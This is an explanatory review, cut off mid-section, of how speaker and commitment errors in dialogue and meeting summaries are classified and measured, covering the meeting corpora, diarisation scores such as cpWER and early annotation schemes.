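# Error taxonomies and benchmarks for speaker and commitment errors in dialogue summarisation

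## What are speaker and commitment errors in a dialogue summary?

Dialogue summarisation turns a conversation, such as a chat, a phone call or a meeting, into a short written account. Language models now do much of this work. Meeting assistants from Microsoft, Google and Zoom serve millions of business meetings a day, according to *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026). Organisations increasingly treat the assistants' output as the record of what people decided.

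A speaker error attributes a statement, view or act to the wrong participant. A commitment error misstates who promised or decided what, by when, how firmly, or whether the person has done it. These errors matter because someone who missed the meeting mostly wants to know who holds which view and who has to do what. Either error can appear in a fluent sentence built from the names and words of the meeting, so a reader without the transcript is unlikely to notice it.

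Recent systems still make both kinds of error. Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft asked three assistants (built on GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) questions about 20 transcripts of product-design, academic and parliamentary meetings, and collected 1,047 bad answers. Of these, 16.0% attributed something to the wrong speaker, 13.4% presented a decision as more final than it was, and 10.4% invented or over-specified an action item, meaning a task agreed in a meeting, with an owner responsible for it. These figures show the mix of failures and not their frequency, because the search procedure looked for hard questions. A language model also did the scoring, and the answers it scored are not quite summaries. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) also found errors about action-item owners in *OSynth*, where an OpenAI system working from audio alone named the right owner just under half the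 time in synthetic meetings.

### One short meeting and four bad summaries

In an invented exchange among three colleagues, Priya asks, "Can someone send the council the budget by Friday?" Tom replies, "I could, but I haven't got the figures. Lena?" Lena answers, "I'll have them Thursday. I can't send it myself, though." Tom says, "OK, then I'll send it."

The transcript of this exchange is the source, the text we check a summary against. A sound summary is "Tom will send the budget by Friday". It takes the person and the promise from Tom's last turn, and the budget and the deadline from Priya's question three turns earlier. A summary is faithful if everything in it is stated in the source or follows from it. This one is faithful even though it is incomplete, since it leaves out that Tom must wait for Lena's figures.

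Four short summaries go wrong in four ways:

| Faulty summary | Error | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Lena will send the budget by Friday" | Speaker error | Tom made the promise |
| "Lena will get the figures and she will send the budget" | Wrong-reference error: "she" points to Lena | Lena gets the figures, Tom sends the budget |
| "Lena can send the budget herself" | Negation error: the "not" has gone | Lena told the others that she can't |
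| "Tom has sent the budget" | Commitment error | Tom promised to send it; nothing shows that he has |

These categories overlap. The speaker error and the wrong-reference error both lead the reader to believe, falsely, that Lena will send the budget. Because that belief is about a promise, both could also be classed as commitment errors. Annotation schemes, the lists of error types and rules people use to label summaries, treat such cases differently. "Tom has sent the budget" is perhaps the most awkward of the four in practice. It has the right person and the right task, but Priya, reading it on Thursday evening, would see no reason to remind him.

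### Garbling the source and adding to it

Any of these errors can also be classed as intrinsic or extrinsic, an older distinction that comes from work on news summarisation. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, and marked every stretch of words that the article did not support. An error is intrinsic if the summary misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that the source lacks. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the source do not count as errors. One of the articles covers the race for London mayor and names Sadiq Khan as a likely rival candidate. One system called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error. Another gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an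 extrinsic error because that name appears nowhere in the article.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines the terms more sharply, with intrinsic content contradicting the source and extrinsic content being impossible to verify from it. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) still uses these definitions. They mostly agree with those of Maynez and colleagues. "Lena will send the budget by Friday" is intrinsic under both, and "Tom will send the budget by Friday so that the council can vote on it" is extrinsic under both, because nobody mentioned a vote. They differ on "Tom has sent the budget". Maynez and colleagues would count this as intrinsic because it distorts words in the source. Under the survey's definitions it is arguably extrinsic, because nothing in the meeting rules out that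 Tom sent the file an hour afterwards.

Speaker errors tend to be intrinsic because the wrong name usually belongs to someone else in the dialogue. A program that looks for names or words that don't appear in the source will therefore miss most of these errors.

Maynez and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy. If an article gives no year for the mayoral election and the summary correctly dates it to 2016, the summary is unfaithful but true. They are willing to accept such additions, though over 90% of the extrinsic errors they found were also false. This allowance matters less for meetings, because a system can't infer from background knowledge who agreed to send the budget and has only the transcript to rely on.

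### Why conversation invites these errors

A news article has one narrator, who writes in the third person and puts the main point first. Copying an article's opening sentences makes a competitive summary, according to the survey *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2022), but a dialogue's content is scattered across turns. In *SAMSum Corpus* (2019), Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues had linguists rate machine summaries of news and dialogue from −1 to 1. News averaged 0.18 and dialogue −0.50. The gap is only a rough measure, because the systems are long obsolete and differed between the two domains. The SAMSum corpus became the standard testing ground. It holds 16,369 messenger-style chats that linguists wrote for it, about three quarters of them between two people. Much of what follows is based on these chats rather than on meetings.

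The most basic difficulty is replacing "I" and "you" with names. Bertsch, Neubig and Gormley (2022), in *He Said, She Said*, isolated this step by having people rewrite SAMSum chats line by line in the third person, which meant resolving an average of 0.9 such pronouns per message. They then trained a model to do the same. Given only the message in which Hannah asks "do you have Betty's number?", the model wrote that Hannah asks John. This is an extrinsic speaker error, the rarer kind, because the chat has no John and Hannah is talking to Amanda. Earlier messages would not have helped, since Hannah's question opens the chat and Amanda has yet to appear. The model also has to be given later messages, and when Bertsch and colleagues supplied the whole chat, two annotators preferred the result in 86% of 22 conversations. "We" is harder to resolve, since it can refer to some of those present,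 all of them, or someone absent, such as a husband. *CADS* (2024), a review of the field, uses the term "speaker challenge" for identifying participants and tracking their actions and references.

Questions and answers also lie in different turns, and the answers are often fragments. Tom's "I could" makes sense only when read with Priya's turn. *DialogSum* (2021), which presents a corpus of spoken dialogues, lists such ellipsis, along with pronouns and interruptions, among the features that distinguish speech from ordinary text. These features can lead a summariser to confuse who does what. In one SAMSum chat, Randolph asks Maya, who is in a pharmacy, to buy him earplugs, and she agrees. A 2019 system summarised this as Randolph buying earplugs for Maya. Gliwa and colleagues trace some errors of this sort to a design that first selects important messages and then rewrites each separately,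 so the request and its reply are never processed together. Current language models read the whole transcript at once, which avoids that problem, but they still have to work out which reply goes with which request.

Speakers also make proposals that others turn down. When Tom says "Lena?" he is half offering her the job, and she declines it. Chen and Yang (2020), in *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, reproduce a SAMSum chat in which James suggests meeting tomorrow, Hannah has plans, and they settle on Saturday at eight. Both days appear in the chat, but the speakers agree only on Saturday. Chen and Yang recorded what made each of 100 SAMSum chats difficult. They found references between speakers or pronouns that had to be resolved in 33%, changes of speaker role (such as from asking to answering) in 30%, and negations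 or rhetorical questions in 20%. None of their categories specifically covers withdrawn proposals. Their own model made wrong-reference errors, such as attributing one person's action to another, in 27% of its summaries of the same chats, and these errors clustered in chats with many pronouns and mutual references.

The last kind of error occurs when a summary's narrator states a speaker's claim as fact. If Lena said that she would have the figures on Thursday, "The figures will be ready on Thursday" makes this error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls it viewpoint distortion and reports it in 20.8% of 192 summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. The paper acknowledges that the category is subjective, and that the error is harmless when little is at stake but a problem when, for instance, a bank's client is talking to an agent. Read strictly, the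 definition covers even "Tom will send the budget by Friday", because the narrator cannot know what Tom will do. "Tom agreed to send the budget by Friday" avoids the problem. The *DialogSum* paper similarly argues that a good summary has to report what people did by speaking, such as agreeing, as well as what they talked about.

### How a benchmark tests an error detector

A benchmark for these errors pairs each source with a system-written summary and a label from human annotators, then compares that label with the verdict of the program under test. The program may be a faithfulness metric, which scores how well the source supports the summary, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model that researchers prompt to decide whether the summary contains an error. For example, the judge misses an error if it accepts "Lena will send the budget by Friday" when annotators have labelled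 that sentence as faulty.

In DIAL-SUMMER, Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 conversations of four or more turns. For each type of error, two annotators marked whether the summary contained it, in which sentence, and why. The authors broke ties and threw out eight poor items. They then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models the same question about each sentence and compared the answers with the human labels.

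Some benchmarks add a fifth element, a human-written reference summary to compare with the system's. The reference is a weak standard for judging commitments because it can itself be wrong. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines most of its errors as mismatches with the reference, and its example chat shows the risk. Hannah would rather that Amanda texted Larry for Betty's number, and Amanda replies that she has just done so. The system's summary says "Amanda will text Larry", which Tang and colleagues mark as an error of modality and tense. Yet the human reference also says that Amanda still needs to contact Larry, so a summary that correctly said she had already texted him would contradict it. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked 150 SAMSum references against their chats and found factual errors in about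 17%. They argue for judging summaries against the source, which seems clearly right when the question is who promised what.

Human labels have their own wobble. The usual measure of it is kappa, the agreement between annotators beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Suppose two people label 100 summaries, each calls 20 of them faulty, and they agree on 84. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bertsch and colleagues report 0.62 for their preference test. Gliwa and colleagues report 0.506 for their quality ratings on dialogues and 0.371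 on news. They used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and they first excluded the few items on which the two raters gave opposite marks.

Balanced accuracy is the common measure of the program's verdicts. It is the average of the share of faulty items the program flags and the share of sound items it passes. Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. If 10 summaries in 100 are faulty, a program that passes all 100 is 90% accurate but finds none of the errors. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

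Balanced accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. A judge that flags 45 of 100 faulty summaries and passes 95 of 100 sound ones scores (45 + 95) / 2 = 70%, even though it misses 55 of the faulty summaries. A judge that flags 95 of the faulty summaries but passes only 45 of the sound ones gets the same score. The score also doesn't measure how often a flag is correct. If 100 of 1,000 summaries are faulty, the first judge will flag 45 of them along with 45 of the 900 sound ones, so half of its flags will be wrong. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on speaker misattribution in DIAL-SUMMER was 70.84%, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell which of the two judges it resembles.

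## What do AMI, ICSI, QMSum and MeetingBank record about who spoke and what was agreed?

A benchmark can only show the errors that its conversations make possible. A summariser can credit a remark to only one wrong participant in a two-person chat, but to any of five in a six-person meeting. If a machine transcribed the meeting, the transcript may already name the wrong speaker. Corpora differ a good deal in how many people speak and how the speech was transcribed, and also in whether anyone marked what the participants decided or promised.

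### AMI's remote-control designers

AMI is a corpus of 100 hours of meetings, recorded by an EU-funded project that was developing software for browsing past meetings. In most of the corpus, as *The AMI Meeting Corpus* (Carletta, Ashby and colleagues, 2005) describes, four people join a fictional electronics company and spend a day designing a television remote control, in four meetings from kick-off to finished design. One plays the project manager, who runs the meetings and writes the minutes. The others play a marketing expert, a user interface designer and an industrial designer. None of them has experience in the role, so a simulated coach e-mails them hints, and simulated superiors send messages that are the same for every group. All the meetings are in English, though many of the participants are not native speakers.

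The AMI organisers first assigned roles at random. According to the AMI Corpus website, people disliked roles that didn't fit them and the teams did badly, so at two of the recording sites the organisers asked participants which roles they wanted.

These roles make speaker errors easier to check, because "the marketing expert" can only be one person. They also make speakers easier to guess. Whoever reports what users want is probably the marketing expert, so a model that ignored the speaker labels would often be right. This kind of guessing doesn't work for colleagues with overlapping jobs, so results on AMI may overstate how well a system tracks who said what.

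The promises are also a little unusual. Each group did in one day what a real team would spread over a longer period, and carried out its agreed actions in the hours between meetings. Most deadlines were therefore probably no later than that afternoon, and nobody is harmed if the remote control is never sold. Because people may behave differently in an artificial task, Carletta and colleagues planned two smaller parts to test how well findings from the role-play carry over. One has other staged tasks, including five meetings in which members of an existing work group plan a simplified office move, and the other has naturally occurring meetings.

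People transcribed the AMI recordings word for word, mostly from each participant's headset microphone, and a second person checked every stretch of speech and silence. The speaker labels are therefore about as dependable as such labels get. In the sample that Carletta and colleagues print, the industrial designer asks the user interface designer, "do you wanna present the potato, or shall I present the Martian?" Both are prototypes. After several interruptions, the user interface designer presents the potato. Even with dependable labels, a summary could easily make a speaker error here by saying that the industrial designer presented the potato, because the industrial designer was the first to mention presenting it.

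### What AMI marks as decided

AMI Corpus' *Annotation* lists the corpus's annotation layers, which include a summary of about 200 words for each annotated meeting. An annotator wrote each summary under four headings: abstract, decisions, problems or issues, and actions. The same annotator then picked out about a tenth of the transcript and linked the chosen utterances to the summary sentences they support, so a reader who doubts a sentence under "actions" can check the utterances behind it. The list gives no figures for agreement between annotators on the summaries.

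The summaries refer to people by role, as in "The project manager talked about the project finances and selling prices", a sentence from *ami and icsi corpora*, a code repository that repackages the annotations. In the same repository, the utterances are labelled with speaker letters such as B. A system given only the letters has to work out which of them is the project manager before it can write such a sentence, and if it gets that wrong, every later mention of the project manager will be wrong as well.

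A further annotation layer covers only decisions. The AMI Corpus's *Coding Instructions for Decision Discussion Segmentation of the AMI Meeting Corpus* (2007) reports an average of about five decisions a meeting, each linked to one to three utterances. Those utterances don't show where the discussion starts or stops, so annotators mark the whole stretch of talk. They also label a stretch "external" if someone outside the meeting had already made the decision, and "recap" if the group is only repeating what it has already discussed.

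The worked examples in these instructions show how much a list of decisions can leave out about a commitment. In one meeting, speaker A asks whether the remote control needs a feature to stop it getting lost. B thinks the prototypes are too distinctive to lose, but D objects that nobody can see a remote under the covers. A suggests a device that makes it beep. C doubts that this would work and suspects it is a gimmick, and B says that a chip with a sound would take more development than they have time for that afternoon. A then ends the discussion by saying "we've decided not to worry about that for now." The list of decisions records this as "There will be no feature to help find the remote when it is misplaced".

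The human-written list omits the words "for now". Unless the group settled the question later in the meeting, the list makes the decision firmer than the speakers did, which is a commitment error in a text that researchers might use as the standard. None of the nine decisions includes a person's name, so the list doesn't record who proposed or settled anything.

In the second example, a speaker announces three new requirements from the company, one of which is that teletext is outdated and the team need not consider it. The annotated decision reads, "The team will not work with teletext". A system that wrote "the team decided to drop teletext" would match that sentence well enough, but the company had already made the decision, and only the "external" mark shows this. Anyone who uses AMI to test commitment errors therefore needs the marks and the linked utterances as well as the summaries.

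### ICSI's researchers and QMSum's questions

The ICSI meetings are real. *MISP-Meeting* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a corpus of Mandarin meetings and compares it with older ones, describes ICSI as 75 research discussions at the institute of that name in Berkeley, all held in one room, with 53 speakers and 72 hours in total. The 59 ICSI meetings for which the paper gives averages have 6.3 speakers and about 8,570 words each, compared with four speakers and 5,570 words for 137 AMI meetings.

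Porada and colleagues note that ICSI has human-made transcripts and anonymised speakers. Annotators wrote summaries for it, as they did for AMI. Its speakers have no assigned roles, so a system has to follow the speaker labels, which makes ICSI a harder test of attribution than AMI. Anonymity also makes the summaries harder to check. An annotator who knows the participants only as codes can't notice, as a colleague might, that an opinion doesn't sound like the person credited with it, and so must trace every claim back through some 800 turns.

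QMSum combines the AMI and ICSI meetings with 36 meetings of parliamentary committees and adds new summaries that each answer a particular question, as Chen and colleagues describe. Khairy and colleagues used the same mix of meetings. Testing a metric on both AMI and QMSum does not provide two independent tests, because QMSum reuses the AMI meetings.

Some of QMSum's questions ask what a named participant thought about a topic. For an AMI meeting, one might be "What did the marketing expert think of the rubber case?" An ordinary summary can avoid speaker errors by naming nobody and reporting that the team discussed the case, but answering this question requires collecting one person's views from turns scattered across the meeting and leaving out everyone else's.

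The format also produces a speaker error that is hard to see. Suppose the question asks what one participant thought, and the answer is "It would feel cheap", but the industrial designer said it. The answer contains no wrong name, since the name is in the question. A program that checks the answer alone against the transcript will pass it because somebody did say this.

### Minutes from councils and project teams

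MeetingBank is far larger than any of these. Porada and colleagues count 3,579 hours of city council meetings in it. It pairs machine transcripts with the councils' minutes, which serve as reference summaries. Its size and its focus on public business have attracted later work, including the TofuEval benchmark.

Official minutes are good evidence that a body took a decision, but often poor evidence of who argued for it. Ghosal, Bojar and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Overview of the Second Shared Task on Automatic Minuting (AutoMin)*. They built a collection called EuroParlMin from European Parliament sessions and the Parliament's own minutes, which often lacked detail about the decisions and kept to formalities such as voting. City councils may write fuller minutes, but the problem is general. If a summary credits an objection to the wrong council member and the minutes never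 mention the objection, comparing the summary with the minutes can't reveal the error.

The same paper describes ELITR, a corpus of English and Czech meetings, most of them about technical projects. A speech recogniser made a first transcript. An annotator corrected it against the audio, added a tag for each speaker, and usually wrote the minutes as well. Annotators then replaced the names of people, projects and organisations with tags such as PERSON4 and deleted anything sensitive. They also linked the utterances in each transcript to the line of the minutes that covers them, with at most one line per utterance. Ghosal and colleagues admit that this limit is a simplification, since one sentence can contain both a decision and a promise. People from outside the projects wrote some of the minutes, and they sometimes left out important matters because they misunderstood the context.

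The tag PERSON4 refers to the same person throughout one ELITR meeting, but ELITR's makers deliberately reshuffled the numbers between meetings to protect privacy. A researcher can therefore check whether PERSON4 promised to write a report, but can't use the next meeting's transcript to check whether that person wrote it, because PERSON4 may be someone else there. The synthetic OSynth corpus does keep its people constant across meetings. ELITR's makers released no audio, so nobody else can check whether a tag is right.

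### SAMSum's short chats

SAMSum, the dataset usually used for error annotation, contains typed chats rather than meetings. Its advantage is that every message carries its sender's name, so the speaker labels don't depend on speech recognition. If a summary names the wrong person, the error comes from the summariser.

Most of the chats have two people, however, so a speaker error usually means swapping one for the other. The promises are also small, such as Maya buying earplugs or Hannah and James meeting on Saturday. Nobody assigns work on behalf of a group or reports a decision made by superiors, and no annotations mark decisions or action items. In a chat, a request usually gets its answer within a few turns, as Priya's does. An AMI meeting averages 536 turns, and the answer may come half an hour later, after three other topics. A system that connects requests to their answers in SAMSum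 may well fail to do so in a meeting.

MediaSum consists of broadcast interviews, in which one person mostly asks questions and another mostly answers, so it is reasonably suited to studying who holds which view but poorly suited to studying who agreed to do what.

| Corpus | Conversations | Source text and speaker labels | Reference | Hard to test with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 100 hours, mostly four people in played roles | Human transcript; letters and roles | Annotators' summaries, with decisions and actions | Who in the group made a decision |
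| ICSI | 72 hours of research meetings | Human transcript; anonymised speakers | Annotators' summaries | Errors that depend on real names |
| QMSum | AMI and ICSI meetings, plus 36 of parliamentary committees | Mostly those of AMI and ICSI | Answers to questions | Anything that no question asks about |
| MeetingBank | 3,579 hours of city councils | Machine transcript | Official minutes | Who argued what |
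| ELITR | 179 meetings in English and Czech | Corrected machine transcript; numbered people | Annotators' minutes | Promises followed from meeting to meeting |
| SAMSum | 16,369 invented chats | Typed messages with the sender's name | Short human summaries | Long discussions and group decisions |

### When the transcript names the wrong person

A commercial assistant starts from a recording, so before summarising it must recognise the words and carry out diarisation, the division of the recording into stretches by speaker. If it attributes Tom's last turn, "OK, then I'll send it", to Lena, the summary "Lena will send the budget by Friday" matches the transcript but is wrong about the meeting. Any metric or judge that compares the summary with this transcript will accept it, and may well reject the correct summary. A careful model might detect a contradiction here, because Lena has just said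 she can't send the budget herself, but many misattributed turns leave no such clue.

*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an AMI recording. The baseline system first ran Google's streaming recogniser, which cuts the audio into segments as people speak, then compared the voice in each segment with a sample from every participant. In the recording, a participant coded FEO072 says "I can explain it", and a second, FEO070, says "Yeah". A third asks whether FEO072 has annotated her code nicely, and FEO072 replies that at the moment it has "a load of rubbish" in it. The recogniser put all four turns into a single segment. The voice comparison had to choose one name for the segment and chose FEO070, so the offer to explain, the question and the reply were all attributed to someone who had said only "Yeah".

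He and colleagues let participants correct such mistakes during the meeting by telling the system, for instance, that someone else had offered to explain. In this example the correction returned the offer to FEO072 but left the rubbish with FEO070. Over the AMI test meetings, the method reduced the time credited to the wrong speaker by 53% compared with the baseline. However, a language model simulated the participants' corrections, and about 79% of those the researchers checked by hand were right. They also noticed that even strong models made subtle mistakes when summarising a correct transcript, so better diarisation removes only part of the problem.

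The problem also affects systems that don't have to work live. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, a review of two meeting transcription competitions, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) report that the best systems still have an error rate above roughly 20% on AMI when the score requires the right speaker as well as the right word. A benchmark that gives the summariser AMI's human transcript excludes these errors.

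### How cpWER counts a misplaced turn

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. It ignores who spoke, so if the system attributes Tom's last turn to Lena and makes no other mistake, the word error rate is zero.

A second score, cpWER, corrects this (the letters "cp" stand for "concatenated minimum-permutation"). The scoring program joins together all the words under each speaker label, and does the same for each real speaker. It then tries out the possible pairings of labels with people, keeps the one that produces the fewest errors, and reports

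cpWER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the substitutions, deletions and insertions under that pairing and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. The search for the best pairing is there because a diarisation system usually knows only "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and the score should not punish it for that.

The budget meeting has 33 words, five of them in Tom's last turn. When those five are attributed to Lena instead, the program counts five deletions for Tom and five insertions for Lena, so cpWER is 10/33, or about 30%. The score can exceed 100% because each misplaced word counts twice.

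cpWER counts each word error equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. If the recogniser transcribes Lena's "can't" as "can", that is one substitution and a cpWER of 3%, but the transcript now has her saying that she can send the budget herself. A transcript with a low cpWER has few words wrong or out of place, but it can still misstate what someone promised.

### Does a summary suffer from wrong speaker labels?

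Cornell and colleagues tested this with the systems from CHiME-8, the more recent of the two competitions they review. They used recordings from NOTSOFAR-1, a set of office meetings with four to eight participants and an average length of only six minutes. They gave each system's transcript to Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for a summary of about 200 words that made clear who said what and who took on which action item. The transcripts used labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", which the researchers first matched to the real speakers as well as they could. They generated eight summaries from each transcript to even out chance differences.

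They scored the summaries mainly with G-Eval, in which a language model (here GPT-4o) rates a summary's consistency, relevance, coherence and fluency against the correct transcript. They also computed UniEval and ROUGE scores by comparing the summaries with ones Gemini wrote from the correct transcript.

The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% for the best system to about 70% for the worst, on a version of cpWER that also requires matching words to lie close together in time. The summaries' scores varied much less, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A system that got about half the words right and assigned them to the right speaker led to summaries that scored about as well as those from a system that got 80% right.

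Cornell and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the correct transcript. In one version they deleted half the words at random. In another they kept every word but assigned each utterance a random speaker, which produced an error rate of 114%. A third version combined the two. They report an appreciable drop in scores only for the versions with missing words.

This result is strange if the scores measure what readers care about. An error rate of 114% means that well over half the words in the second version were attributed to the wrong speaker. The prompt told Gemini to report who said what, so its summaries must have attributed many statements to the wrong people. GPT-4o had the correct transcript to compare them with, so if its ratings hardly changed, it probably gave little weight to the names.

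Cornell and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that language models are remarkably good at recovering from a faulty transcript. This is plausible for garbled words, which a model can often guess from the rest of the sentence, but much less plausible for speakers. For example, a model can't work out from the words "OK, then I'll send it" that Tom said them.

The correlations support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Across 1,760 pairs of system and meeting, excluding the deliberately spoiled transcripts, the transcript's error rate had a correlation of −0.54 with G-Eval's consistency rating. Consistency is the rating that wrong attributions should lower, so a moderate correlation is reassuring. The correlation with UniEval's consistency score was only −0.07. The error rate combines misheard and misplaced words, so even the −0.54 correlation doesn't show how much speaker-label errors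 lowered the ratings.

In preliminary trials, the researchers also left out the instruction to attribute statements. The summaries then became too generic, and transcript quality no longer correlated appreciably with any score. Leaving out names prevents misattribution, but it also omits who agreed to do what, such as who will send the budget.

In a Mandarin study, Chen and colleagues found a direct correlation between speech recognition quality and summary coherence. They gave the recogniser the true speaker boundaries, so only the recognised words varied, and the study can't show how errors in those boundaries affect summaries.

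### The same person in the next meeting

Commitments often outlast a meeting. If Tom promises on Monday to send the budget and reports on Thursday that he has sent it, a task-tracking assistant has to identify both speakers as the same person. Ordinary cpWER can't test this, because it is calculated using the best pairing of labels and people for each recording separately.

*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) uses a stricter version called SI-cpWER, for "speaker identified". The formula is the same, but a single pairing of speakers and labels must hold for the whole corpus. Suppose a system labels Tom "P1" on Monday, then fails to recognise his voice on Thursday and labels him "P9". Both transcripts are otherwise perfect, so cpWER is zero. Under SI-cpWER, Tom can be P1 or P9 but not both. If he spoke 14 words on Monday and 10 on Thursday, SI-cpWER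 pairs him with P1 and counts his Thursday words as 10 deletions for Tom and 10 insertions for an unknown speaker, P9.

The study ran eight systems on 129 NOTSOFAR meetings with 12 speakers in total, once as recorded and once with added noise. It also used recordings of two dinner parties from an older CHiME competition, cut into pieces of about five minutes to imitate a series of meetings. Every system began with no knowledge of anyone's voice and had to recognise people when they returned.

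| System | Mean cpWER | Mean SI-cpWER | SI-cpWER, meetings as recorded | SI-cpWER, meetings with noise | SI-cpWER, dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThyVoice | 46.90 | 47.13 | 34.89 | 51.27 | 55.24 |
| ElevenLabs | 40.47 | 54.75 | 36.13 | 53.89 | 74.22 |
| SE-DiCoW | 41.87 | 55.22 | 32.24 | 49.54 | 83.88 |

ThyVoice has the lowest mean SI-cpWER, 47.13 against 54.75 for the next system. It belongs to the company Foyer, where all three authors worked when they built and tested it, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Even in their own results, the openly available SE-DiCoW beats ThyVoice on the office meetings, with and without noise. On those meetings, ThyVoice leads ElevenLabs by 1.2 points on the original recordings and 2.6 with noise. More than four fifths of ThyVoice's lead in the mean comes from the two dinner parties. The rival systems also all relied on one outside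 service to recognise returning voices, while ThyVoice used its own method, so the comparison partly reflects that difference.

More broadly, a system can tell people apart well within one recording but fail to identify them as the same people in the next. ElevenLabs has the best mean cpWER of all eight systems, yet its error rate on the dinner parties rises from 44% to 74% when each person has to keep one identity across recordings. Some systems failed to match nearly everyone across recordings. The transcripts that used OpenAI's diarisation contained 71 identities for the 12 people in the meetings as recorded.

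Overlapping talk seems to be one cause. In a smaller experiment on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues compared two versions of ThyVoice. SI-cpWER was 41% when the system learned each voice only from moments when that person spoke alone, and 68% when it also used moments when others were talking, although cpWER within each meeting hardly changed. Overlap matters for promises because people often make them while someone else is still speaking.

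The researchers played each system separate office meetings in a fixed order, so the study provides little evidence of how well a system performs when the same colleagues meet repeatedly over weeks. They scored only transcripts and left it to future work to test whether these errors change the owner of an action item in a summary.

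## How did the first annotation schemes classify wrong speakers, wrong references and negations?

Between 2021 and 2023, five research groups drew up or adapted annotation schemes for dialogue summaries. Most of their evidence comes from SAMSum's short chats, and the systems whose summaries they labelled are now obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest. At least two of the groups took their categories from FRANK, a scheme for news summaries.

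### FRANK's categories for news

Earlier annotators of news summaries had mostly marked them as factual or not. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, set out to record the kinds of mistake in each summary. They started from the semantic frame, which describes an event through a predicate (usually a verb) and its participants. In "Tom will send the budget by Friday", the predicate is "send", Tom and the budget are the main participants, and "by Friday" is a circumstance. FRANK classifies mistakes in any of these parts, and adds two categories for mistakes in how statements connect and two for statements that nobody can check against the article.

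| FRANK category | What is wrong | The same error in the budget meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | "Tom refused to send the budget" |
| Entity | A main participant or its attributes, including participants who have swapped places | "Lena will send the budget" |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or modality | "Tom will send the budget by Thursday" |
| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "Lena will get the figures and she will send the budget" |
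| Discourse link | The order of events, or what caused what | "Tom will send the budget, and then Lena will get the figures" |
| Out of article | Content that the source lacks | "Tom will send the budget so that the council can vote on it" |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The budget Tom Friday have send" |

The paper's examples come from a text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US regulator approved in 2019. A summary in which the regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine that year contains an entity error, and one in which it rejected the Ebola vaccine contains a predicate error. Negation has no category of its own. "Lena can send the budget herself" would probably count as a predicate error too, though an annotator could call it a circumstance error, because that category includes modality (words such as "can" and "may").

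Entity error is the awkward category for dialogue because it covers a wrong vaccine as well as a wrong person. You can't tell from a count of entity errors how often a summary credits something to the wrong speaker.

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DM and XSum, and collected 2,250 summaries of these articles by older systems. Three crowd workers read each sentence in the context of its summary, decided whether it was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more error categories. Workers first had to score above 85% on a test of the scheme, and the researchers kept checking their work with planted errors.

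A majority of workers found an error in 43% of the CNN/DM summaries, which average three sentences, and in 92% of the one-sentence XSum summaries. Entity and coreference errors were the most common on CNN/DM. The XSum summaries had mostly out-of-article and entity errors, and being single sentences, they had no links between sentences to mark. Newer systems did better on CNN/DM, with errors in 27% of summaries by the language model BART, compared with 74% for the oldest system. The newer systems improved mainly on predicates, participants and circumstances, so coreference and linking errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors. This suggested that coreference errors would be a problem in summarising dialogue, where pronouns are frequent.

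### Payton's clothes and Max's books

Coreference was also the concern of Liu, Shi and Chen (2021), in *Coreference-Aware Dialogue Summarization*, who wanted to improve BART by telling it which names and pronouns in a chat refer to the same person. To see which errors this removed, they labelled summaries with four types:

- Missing information: the summary is incomplete compared with the human-written reference.
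- Redundant information: the summary contains superfluous content compared with the reference.
- Wrong references: the summary connects an action with the wrong participant or mention.
- Incorrect reasoning: the summary draws a wrong conclusion from several turns.

Liu and colleagues illustrate wrong references with a SAMSum chat in which Max asks Payton for good sites to buy clothes from. Payton sends some links and later mentions a love of reading. In BART's summary, Payton is looking for places to buy clothes and Max enjoys books. Both are speaker errors because each attributes one participant's wish or taste to the other, but a pronoun that pointed to the wrong person would get the same label. Liu and colleagues give no such example of incorrect reasoning, so it is unclear whether that category would cover a misread promise.

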